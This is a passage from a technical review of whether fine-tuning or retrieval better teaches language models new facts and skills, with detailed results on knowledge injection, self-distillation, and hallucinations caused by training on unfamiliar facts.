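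Allen-Zhu and Li found an extreme case of this with a small model they trained from scratch on invented biographies. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, a model trained first on the biographies and then on questions about some of the people could not answer questions about the others. It could when the biographies and questions were mixed together in training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, cite the same work for the finding that a model must also see a fact in enough different sentences, or it memorises the sentence without learning the fact. In their example, remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is memorisation, while being able to use the information in any context is knowledge.

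Zucchet and colleagues adapted the biographies to track learning step by step. Each invented person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the test sentences used wordings that the model had not seen for that person. A model with 44 million weights first quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common. It then stopped improving for a period that grew longer with the number of people in the data. It began to learn which attributes belonged to whom only after this plateau.

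During the plateau, the model was developing the internal connections needed for recall. In models of this type, an early layer combines the parts of a person's name, later layers use the name to look up stored information, and a final layer picks out the attribute needed to complete the sentence. Until those connections exist, the error signal from a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name. A large pretrained model already has such connections, so the plateau may not carry over to fine-tuning. But the first phase resembles the mistakes that Zhao and colleagues saw, in which models attached plausible numbers to the wrong things.

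The order in which a text states a fact also matters. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to recall that B is A. Suppose the billing company's release notes state that "`send_invoice` is now `issue_invoice`". Training on this sentence teaches the model to predict the new name from the old one, but not the reverse. The fine-tuned model may be able to answer what replaced `send_invoice` but not what `issue_invoice` used to be called, which a programmer might ask before searching old code for calls to update. Retrieval should avoid this problem because it puts the sentence with both names in the prompt.

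A model may fail to use a fact even when it can state it directly. Zhao and colleagues asked questions that did not mention a trained fact but were easier to answer with it. One question was how many members of the Australian parliament a High Commissioner might realistically meet in a four-year term, and the relevant fact was that an invented diplomat had met 107. Accuracy on these questions was low for every training format. Training on worked examples of reasoning helped most, but made the models worse at answering direct questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect a link to the reversal curse and to what other researchers call the random access problem, a difficulty in recalling something from the middle of a memorised document, but they did not test either explanation.

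The comparison with in-context learning is somewhat unfair, as they acknowledge. Placing a fact in the prompt also hints that it is relevant, whereas the fine-tuned model has to recall the diplomat without that hint. But users of a fine-tuned model usually can't provide the hint either, since they rarely know which fact their question depends on.

### Practising questions before reading

Developers usually train a model on new documents first and teach it to answer questions afterwards. Jiang and colleagues reversed the order. They first used 1,720 articles about other films, with about five questions for each, to teach the model how people ask for information. They then trained it on the 256 new articles. Training included no questions about the new films.

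| Exact answers to questions about the new films (%) | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| New articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then questions about the other films | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Questions and articles about the other films, then the new articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| No training, right article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

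A further version, which trained first on questions on their own, raised the smaller model's score to 48.1%. The questions were about other films, so the gain can't come from having seen the answers, as it might have in supervised fine-tuning on the events of 2024.

Llama-2 7B scored 38.2% when each training question came before its article, in blocks, and 27.2% when it came after. Jiang and colleagues ruled out forgetting as the reason the usual order did poorly, since repeating the new articles during the question stage did not help. Giving extra weight to the words in an article that could serve as answers did not help either. They suggest that a model that has already learned how information is retrieved to answer questions stores new information in a form that is easier to retrieve that way. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't show what changes inside the model.

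The benefit partly carries over to other material. The smaller model scored 36.9% after practice on articles about subjects other than film, compared with 23.6% after training on the same material in the usual order. On the invented biographies, practice on unrelated Wikipedia articles raised accuracy from 29.6% to 58.1%, but the untrained model scored 95.2% with the biography in its prompt. On 93 questions that Jiang and colleagues collected from real Google searches, the score rose from 21.5% to 29.0%.

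This remedy takes the least work because it needs no rewritten versions of the new documents, but it leaves the largest gap between the trained model and the same model with the right article in its prompt. The 7-billion-weight model remained 24 points behind, and the larger model, without the extra round of questions, was about 16 points behind. Training until the model could recite the articles also made it lose some older knowledge, a loss that Jiang and colleagues measured with an established set of questions about Wikipedia.

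### Turning a small collection into a large one

Well-known facts appear in hundreds of different texts in a model's pretraining data, while a company's manual mentions most facts once. Paraphrasing is the simplest way to add variety, and it helped in Ovadia and colleagues' experiment. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) found that the benefits of paraphrasing level off early, and developed a method called EntiGraph to produce texts that differ in more than their wording.

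In EntiGraph, a language model first lists the important people, places and concepts in a document. Then, for many pairs and triplets from the list, the model receives the document again and writes about how those items are related in it. For the billing manual, one text might explain how `issue_invoice` depends on the customer record, and another how currency codes affect refunds. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the list, so even a short document can yield a lot of text.

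Yang and colleagues applied this to QuALITY, the reading test that Han and colleagues used later. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the test's 1.3 million tokens of text into 455 million, then trained Llama 3 8B on the result for two passes, mixing in some general text to limit forgetting. The model's closed-book accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, and each doubling of the training text added about the same number of points. Training on the original documents alone lowered its accuracy. Without this training, the model scored 60.4% with retrieval, so EntiGraph gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. Combining EntiGraph training with retrieval raised accuracy to 62.6%.

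None of the added text contains new information about the documents, so the gain needs an explanation. Yang and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model. A document may state that A is connected to B in one place and that B is connected to C in another, without ever connecting A to C. They assume that a model trained on the document learns only the connections it states. Rewriting picks pairs at random and, if a chain of stated connections joins them, writes the missing connection out. Accuracy after t rewritten texts is then approximately

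accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a_k)^t)

p is the share of connections that the document states outright, and C depends on the share of pairs that a chain of stated connections can join. The sum runs over groups of pairs, where μ(k) is the share of joinable pairs in group k and a_k is the chance that a single new text covers a given pair in that group. Each term (1 − a_k)^t shrinks as t grows. Progress is fast at first because pairs with a high a_k are covered early, and the rest take much longer.

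As the amount of rewritten text grows, accuracy approaches a ceiling of p + C. If each item in a very large document has two stated connections on average, C is about 63% in this model. The formula fits the measured accuracies closely, although one with this many adjustable values would fit most smooth curves. Its more useful implication is that rewriting can bring out only what follows from the source.

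In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to rewrite a text. Llama 3.1 8B first proposes ways to study a given document, such as drawing up a timeline, inventing quiz questions or comparing the topic with a familiar one. It then applies each of them to the document separately and is trained on the results. Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words with this method and with each simpler one. They tested the trained models on SimpleWikiQA, which covers obscure facts from Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, which covers companies' financial filings and often requires calculation.

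| Correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| No training, right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

Lin and colleagues attribute Active Reading's lead on SimpleWikiQA to variety, since its texts shared fewer phrases with each other than those from the other methods. Better coverage of the tested facts does not seem to explain the lead. In a check of 100 test questions, the generated question-answer pairs covered more of the answers than Active Reading's texts did.

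On SimpleWikiQA, closed-book recall matched oracle context in a comparison that used a base model, one not trained to follow instructions, and such models often make poor use of a document. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 90.6% with the same documents in its prompt. Lin and colleagues did not test a working retrieval system, but they note that good ones come close to oracle context on these questions, and conclude that a substantial gap remains between closed-book recall and retrieval. The QuALITY comparison has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues' search program found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so Llama 3's score of 60.4% must reflect how well it used the passages. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in its prompt. Some of the cases in which fine-tuning has caught up with retrieval, probably including Han and colleagues' result on QuALITY, involve a small model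 that makes poor use of the text it is given.

Their model also had little to learn, since the documents for SimpleWikiQA make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added other articles, so that the model trained on four and then sixteen times as many, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially, similar to the drop Zhao and colleagues found as the number of facts grew. The wrong answers were again plausible. When asked who received a certain engineering award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year.

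Raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in far more ordinary pretraining text reversed the decline. Lin and colleagues then rewrote all 6 million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens of text and trained on it four times, along with an equal amount of general text, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. The resulting model scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA benchmark, the source of SimpleWikiQA's questions, compared with 7.3% for the original model and 17.1% for Llama 3.1 405B. Few companies could afford that much training, however.

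### A model as its own teacher

A model that does well with a document in its prompt already has the ability that fine-tuning is supposed to produce. Self-distillation uses this model as the teacher and trains a copy of it, the student, to give the same answers without the document.

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, used this to teach facts from four collections of about 200 documents each: Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Each collection contained between 250,000 and 370,000 tokens. The model first writes questions about a document and answers to them, with enough randomness to make them varied. The teacher then processes each question and answer with the document in its prompt, and the student does so without it. At every position in the answer, both assign a probability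 to each possible next token. Training changes a LoRA adapter in the student to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

L = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σᵥ T(v) × ln(T(v) / S(v))

N is the number of tokens in the answer, i is a position in it, v is a possible next token, and T(v) and S(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for v at position i. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

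In an answer about the billing library, the teacher might give "issue" a probability of 0.95 after the word "call", while the student gives it 0.001. That one token contributes 0.95 × ln(950), or about 6.5, to the sum. For an ordinary word such as "the", the document makes no difference, so the two copies give it nearly the same probability and the contribution is close to zero. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, pushes the probability of every word in the sample answer towards 1, even where other words would have been equally good. Kujanpää and colleagues argue that this wastes training and damages what the model already does well.

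Each collection had 1,000 test questions and, for each of these, 30 training questions generated from the documents alone. The table gives averages over the four collections.

| Correct answers (%) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.5 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| Self-distillation | 79.2 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Retrieval, no training | 86.8 | 89.2 | 90.1 |

For comparison, Qwen2.5-14B scored about 32% without training or retrieval. Llama-3-8B came within a point of retrieval after about a day of training on a single GPU. With more training questions it reached 90.5%, slightly ahead of retrieval. This lead is small, given that a language model graded the answers and a manual check found about 2% of the grades clearly wrong. The smallest model stayed more than seven points behind retrieval. On HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, Kujanpää and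 colleagues report a substantial gain in closed-book accuracy but do not claim to have matched retrieval.

A larger teacher usually made results worse. When Llama-3-70B both wrote the answers and served as the teacher, the 8-billion-parameter student did worse on three of the four collections. Lin and colleagues saw something similar with Active Reading, where an 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on texts it had written itself and 62.3% after training on texts by a 70-billion-parameter model. Kujanpää and colleagues suspect that the student's training goes into imitating an unfamiliar style. If so, ordinary fine-tuning is weak partly because people commonly have the best available model write the training answers.

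Self-distillation reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. Llama-3-8B's average on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 38.3% to 31.9% after supervised fine-tuning and to 34.0% after self-distillation. Mixing in general instructions, with a penalty for any change in the model's responses to them, raised the average to 37.2%, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well.

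The same procedure works if the teacher's prompt contains a demonstration of a task instead of a document. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) applied it to facts and skills. The facts came from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. The skills were answering undergraduate chemistry questions, clinical reasoning and choosing the right call to a software tool from its API description. In their version, the student writes its own answer during training and the teacher assesses it token by token, so the student is corrected on its own mistakes. They report higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning on both facts and skills, with much less forgetting. When one model learned the three skills in succession, self-distillation preserved the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, performance on each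 skill dropped as soon as training on the next began.

The same procedure improves both kinds of learning, which gives some support to Zhao and colleagues' view that they are not fundamentally different. It also makes fine-tuning depend on in-context learning, because the student learns to imitate the teacher and gains little if the teacher can't use the material in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether the teacher could do so for the tool calls. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call in 42% of cases on its own and in all of them with a demonstration. They also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning sound in every one, which they take as evidence that it was not merely copying. However, each demonstration was an expert's response to the same request the model then had to answer. The perfect score shows that the teacher was reliable, but a user with a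 new request would have at best a demonstration of a similar one.

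## Does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts make a model hallucinate more?

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model hallucinate more, meaning that it gives wrong answers to other questions it used to answer correctly. In most experiments the damage appears late in training, as the model learns the new facts, and some training methods prevent most of it. Nearly all the evidence comes from short factual questions answered closed-book. Retrieval can't cause this damage because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it can produce false answers in other ways.

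### Sorting questions by what a model knows

In a 2023 talk, before anyone had measured the effect properly, John Schulman argued that fine-tuning teaches a model to make things up because it rewards the model for answering every training question, whether or not it knows the answer. Testing this requires a way to tell which facts are new to the model.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found one by asking the model each question 170 times. They used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model, before any training to follow instructions. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from a public database of facts. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four different worked examples. They recorded the model's most probable answer to each prompt, plus 16 answers drawn with some randomness,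 and sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Correct answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer, under all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer, under some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random draws | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
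| Unknown | None | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

Few questions seem to have been wrongly classified as unknown, since the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly even after fine-tuning on other questions.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs each and varied the share of unknown pairs from 0% to 100%, keeping the mix of question types the same. They updated all the model's weights and trained for 50 passes, long enough for the model to learn every pair. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions.

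### Slow learning, then lost accuracy

The model learned the unknown pairs much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known pairs but few of the unknown ones. Developers often stop training at this peak, a practice called early stopping. At that point the unknown pairs had done almost no harm, since removing them from the training data barely changed test accuracy.

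When training continued for 50 passes, accuracy was lower the more unknown pairs the training set contained, with drops of up to 14 percentage points. Models trained only on known pairs lost very little accuracy from the same long training, so the extra passes were not the main problem.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression, fitted to measurements taken after every pass on every training set:

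accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × N_kn / |D| − 8.3 × N_unk / |D|

Accuracy is in per cent, |D| is the number of training pairs, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and unknown pairs that the model has learned so far. The fit explains 86% of the variation (R² = 0.86). If half of the pairs are unknown, and the model has learned all the known ones and a tenth of the unknown ones, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42, or about 40.1%. Once the model has learned the remaining unknown pairs, the formula gives 36.4%, a drop of 3.7 points. With such a training set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. The formula is two or three points too low at both stages, but its predicted drop is close to the measured 4.2 points.

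Accuracy also fell, by up to six points, on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For these, the same regression gave coefficients of +3.2 for known pairs and −3.0 for unknown ones (R² = 0.95). Learning where some unfamiliar places are could thus make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

The experiment measures lost accuracy on other closed-book questions. Gekhman and colleagues treat this loss as hallucination because the training data could not have taught the model any of the test answers. Differences between models must then come mostly from questions that the original model could answer. In the extreme case, a model trained only on unknown pairs answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly at early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes.

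Many people would call this forgetting. The measure doesn't show whether the weights no longer contain a fact or the model just fails to recall it. It also doesn't count false claims in longer answers, which are what most users mean by hallucination. Forgetting and hallucination are closely linked in this setting, however, because training only on questions and short answers gives the model no examples of declining to answer, so when it loses a fact, it gives a false one instead.

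### Which questions suffer

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined which questions a model answers less accurately after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and used continued pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model for three passes on questions about half of those 2,000 people and tested it on questions about the other half. In four variants, they replaced all the training questions about one attribute with questions about the 1,000 people the model had never seen.

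| Accuracy (%) by attribute made unfamiliar | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Major | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy fell by about half or more on the affected attribute, and by about 1.5 points on average on the other attributes. It fell more on the real-world questions than on those other attributes, probably because the training data contained no familiar examples of such questions. Repeating the experiment with real facts from EntityQuestions gave the same pattern.

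A few unfamiliar facts did much more harm when the training data contained no familiar facts about the same attribute. When familiar examples were included, accuracy declined slowly at first. For the billing library, this suggests that a company training a model on new argument lists should also include questions about functions whose arguments have not changed.

Dang and colleagues also tested twelve tasks that require some reasoning about a fact, such as naming the academic field that a person's major belongs to. Training on unfamiliar people in one of these tasks lowered accuracy on that task by about 26 points on average. Accuracy fell only a little on the other reasoning tasks, including those about the same attribute, but fell more on plain questions about that attribute.

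The wording of the questions seems to explain this. Dang and colleagues rewrote each task in several ways and measured how much scores dropped on the new versions. When the wording was similar, scores fell by 18.8 points if the meaning was the same and 16.6 if it was different. When the wording was different, they fell by only 6.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. The model was thus more likely to fail on a similarly worded question with a different meaning, such as "What is the first letter of the field that this person's major belongs to?", than on a thorough rewording of the original question.

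Continued pretraining on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate on familiar ones. When Dang and colleagues trained on the questions and answers as plain text, unfamiliar birth years lowered accuracy on familiar ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. With ten times as much data, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 13.0%. They attribute the larger drop to the greater number of weight updates. This is a concern for methods such as EntiGraph, which greatly increase the amount of training text.

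### Why learning one fact damages another

Schulman's explanation is about behaviour. According to Dang and colleagues' summary, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those answers were confident statements of fact, the model answers confidently too. This finding concerns questions the model could never answer correctly, so it doesn't directly explain why the model would lose answers it used to give reliably.

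One experiment by Gekhman and colleagues fits the behavioural explanation. They replaced the answers to all the unknown training questions with "I don't know", and long training no longer lowered the model's accuracy on the questions it still answered, even though the training questions were as unfamiliar as before. But the replacement also removed the new facts, so the result fits equally well with the view that storing those facts lowers accuracy.

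Zucchet and colleagues favour that second view. After their small model had learned one set of invented biographies, they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, and adding more new people made the collapse worse. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this loss. The researchers then reproduced the main pattern in a tiny network that only stored associations and had no attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between words. They conclude that new facts corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

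The early collapse is hard to reconcile with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that unknown facts do little harm until the model learns them. If the collapse also occurred in large models, early stopping would not help. However, the small model was trained only on biographies, while PaLM 2-S improved at first because it was learning how to answer the questions. That improvement may have hidden some early losses.

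A third explanation is that models give newly learned answers to the wrong questions. According to Dang and colleagues' summary, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become much more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that several unfamiliar towns are in Greece might therefore place other towns there too.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of these explanations so far. The researchers first repeated the earlier experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown pairs. Accuracy on highly known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown pairs, accuracy stayed stable and finished at 95.8%.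 Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, finishing 11 to 12 points lower with unknown facts than without them.

They then taught the model invented places and the countries they belong to. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the place-like names, but by no more than 4 after training on the identifiers.

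This result counts against several explanations in their simplest form:

- If the model had run out of room for facts, a million identifiers should have displaced old facts too.
- If it had simply learned to answer without grounds, both sets should have taught it to, since both consisted of unfamiliar questions with confident answers.
- If the new answers had become more probable everywhere, both sets should have done similar harm, because both used the same real countries as answers.

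The damage also increased gradually as the names became more like those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate sets of names by replacing one or two parts of each place-like name with parts of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each set were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts from each set.

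| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Place-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject, its key, to an answer. Let k_new be the key of a new place, a its country, and k_old the key of a place that the model already knows. One small training step on the new fact changes the score of any answer y for the old place by

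Δscore(y) = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the model's output directions for the two answers, and ū is the average of such directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. Angle brackets denote dot products. The first gives the size of the push towards y, and the second gives how much of that push reaches the old place. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes more likely to place Milan in Greece, because the two keys overlap. A random identifier's key overlaps much less with Milan's, so learning a fact about that identifier affects the model's answer for Milan less.

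On this account, the spread of new answers that Sun and colleagues observed and the corruption of old facts that Zucchet and colleagues observed could be the same process. The account also fits Dang and colleagues' finding that damage depends more on wording than on meaning. Resemblance is therefore the best-supported explanation, although a modified version of the behavioural one may also be right. A model might learn to guess only when a question contains something that looks like an unfamiliar place name. Training on identifiers would then teach it to guess only about identifiers.

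Researchers also disagree about which part of the model is responsible. Dang and colleagues found that models trained on unfamiliar facts pay less attention to the person's name in a question, and that restricting changes to the attention layers' output reduced the damage. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention changed very little. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model, which suggests that those layers are responsible. Changes in the feed-forward layers might still shift attention, because they alter the input to later attention layers.

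None of these experiments involved code, but the explanation suggests a risk for the billing library. The new `issue_invoice` closely resembles other function names, including those in unrelated billing packages. Training on it may help displace `send_invoice`, as intended, but may also damage the model's knowledge of functions that have not changed.

### What reduces the damage

The simplest remedies keep the model from learning the new facts. One is to stop training early. Another is to remove unknown pairs from the training data, which barely reduced accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. The developers of Llama 3 report that they likewise chose instruction examples that matched what the model knew from pretraining. These remedies suit a developer who wants to teach a format or a tone, but not one who wants the model to learn facts from release notes.

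Fine-tuning only on the best-known facts is not ideal either. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on maybe-known facts alone gave the highest accuracy at early stopping, 43.6% compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. After 50 passes, accuracy with maybe-known facts had fallen only to 43.2%. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model trained only on highly known facts answered 4% to 5% of the weakly known questions, compared with about 14% after ordinary fine-tuning.

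Training a model to say "I don't know" leads to fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones. Gekhman and colleagues report that accuracy on answered questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8% at early stopping, but the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. Out of 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model that always answered. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

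Kaplan and colleagues compared methods that might let a model learn new facts while keeping the old ones. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at the end of training, using the best setting they found for each alternative to self-distillation.

| Method | Old facts answered correctly (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights | 80.4 | 90.9 |
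| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| The same, stronger for weights important to known facts | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, though it still learned to answer in the right format. Kaplan and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about how much of the attention block can be trained. One appendix states that restricting training to the attention block is not enough and that only a single component of it may change, but in the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, both approaches worked about equally well.

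LoRA reduced the loss by about five points. Only self-distillation came close to both aims. The teacher here is a copy of the model frozen after one pass over known facts, with no document in its prompt. The student trains on the new facts as usual, but with an added penalty when its next-token probabilities drift from the teacher's. A penalty on changes to the weights worked much less well, which fits the explanation based on overlapping keys. That penalty limits how much the weights change in total, but it doesn't stop those changes from shifting the model's answers about Milan.

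The benefit was smaller in a more realistic test. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset that contains some facts incidentally. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the best level seen in any run, compared with 1.7 points after self-distillation and 0.9 after attention-only training. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from its level before training, or about six of the 229 test questions. Ordinary instruction data may therefore do much less harm than a training set in which half of the facts are new.

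Including familiar facts in the training data also helps. Zucchet and colleagues mixed the original biographies into the new data, which helped the model recover old facts by the end of training but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Dang and colleagues trained first on unfamiliar people only, then on familiar ones, which made up 20% of all the data. Accuracy on the invented biographies came close to that of a model trained on familiar facts throughout, and was clearly better than when they shuffled the same data together. A 5% share also helped. These gains concern old facts, so a company using the method would need to check that the model retains the new ones after the final stage.

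Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, tried to widen a model's knowledge in two steps. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on maybe-known facts and retested it on all the others. They then added the facts that had become maybe known to the training data for a second round, along with some highly known facts to limit forgetting. The first round moved about 2,500 of the 71,855 unknown facts into a higher category without training on them, but it also moved about 7,100 of the 34,426 highly known facts into a lower one. Some of these changes are noise, because a fact near a boundary can change category on a retest. Still, the result suggests that leaving out unknown facts does not prevent all forgetting, and that this method teaches the model few entirely new facts.

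### When retrieved text does not settle the question

Gekhman and colleagues distinguish answers that conflict with facts about the world, which the fine-tuning experiments measure, from answers that conflict with the text the model was given. A model with retrieval can produce both. It can misread an accurate passage, repeat an error from an inaccurate one, or invent an answer when the passage contains none.

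The last case can occur even when search works. Suppose a programmer asks whether `issue_invoice` accepts payments in Bitcoin. Search finds the right page, which gives the function's three arguments and an example with "EUR" but no list of permitted currencies. The text is relevant but insufficient, so the best reply is that the answer isn't in the documentation. A model that answers "yes, use BTC" has hallucinated, even though the search succeeded by most measures of search quality.

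The experiments on obscure facts can't show how often this happens. Soudani and colleagues marked any response that didn't contain the reference answer as wrong, so "I don't know" and an invented birthplace both counted as errors. Their error rates are therefore only an upper limit on the hallucination rate. Most other comparisons in the previous sections have the same weakness.

A model may struggle to use even adequate text if its content is unfamiliar. Gekhman and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues (2023), who found that models perform poorly when the prompt contains new knowledge. Li and colleagues go further and argue that text in a prompt must relate to what the model already knows. That seems too strong, given how well models answered questions about new events and invented people when the prompt included the right passage. Their claim may apply more to material that takes specialist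 knowledge to interpret.

A fine-tuned model still needs to recognise unanswerable questions, as the impossible dates in *FineTuneBench* showed. With retrieval, a developer can correct a bad passage at its source. But when fine-tuning damages an old fact, the error persists in every later conversation that depends on that fact, and testing only the new facts will not reveal it.

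## Is fine-tuning better for formats, narrow tasks and coding conventions?

Fine-tuning is better for some narrow tasks, such as planning puzzles, but its advantage is less general than the rule of thumb suggests. Output formats often need no training. Retrieval did about as well as fine-tuning or better on in-house code, the task closest to the "syntax, style and rules" for which the rule recommends fine-tuning. Training on a skill can also cause severe forgetting, as can training on unfamiliar facts.

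### Planning puzzles and word labels

Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, tested whether a model learns a skill better from training on examples or from seeing the same number of examples in its prompt. They used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion weights. They trained either all the weights (full fine-tuning) or a LoRA adapter of rank 4. The prompts could be up to 32,000 tokens long, and the main comparison used 64 or 128 examples.

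Full fine-tuning and LoRA both did much better than prompting on two planning puzzles, Blocksworld and Logistics. In Blocksworld, the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. In Logistics, it has to route packages by truck and plane.

The results were different for tasks that label each word in a sentence, for example as a noun, a verb or one of 15 other categories. Prompting was ahead on four such tasks with 64 examples, and the gap nearly closed with 128. On the noun-and-verb task, Gemma scored 83.5% with one example in its prompt and 89.4% with 128. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that the model had probably seen similar tasks in pretraining, so it may have used the examples mostly to learn which labels to use. The model can also often copy a label from a similar word in an example, but it has no plan to copy for a new arrangement of blocks.

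However, the paper is inconsistent about word labelling. In its comparison across tasks, prompting does better than full fine-tuning at 64 examples, but according to the caption of another chart, the model masters the task with full fine-tuning at that number and learns it only partially with prompting.

Neither prompting nor full fine-tuning taught Gemma to find the word that governs each word in a sentence. Prompting scored 9.6%. Full fine-tuning scored 100% on the sentences it was trained on but only about 20% on new ones, even with 1,024 training examples. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, adding examples to the prompt made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy.

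The results for Gemma show what a small model can learn from a prompt, and the strongest current models may learn much more. According to Bohnet and colleagues' summary, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that prompts with many examples could match fine-tuning on some tasks, including translation into languages with little training data.

### Forgetting after skill training

Full fine-tuning on word labelling reduced Gemma's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, to zero within a few training steps. When given other tasks, the model labelled the words of the instructions instead of following them.

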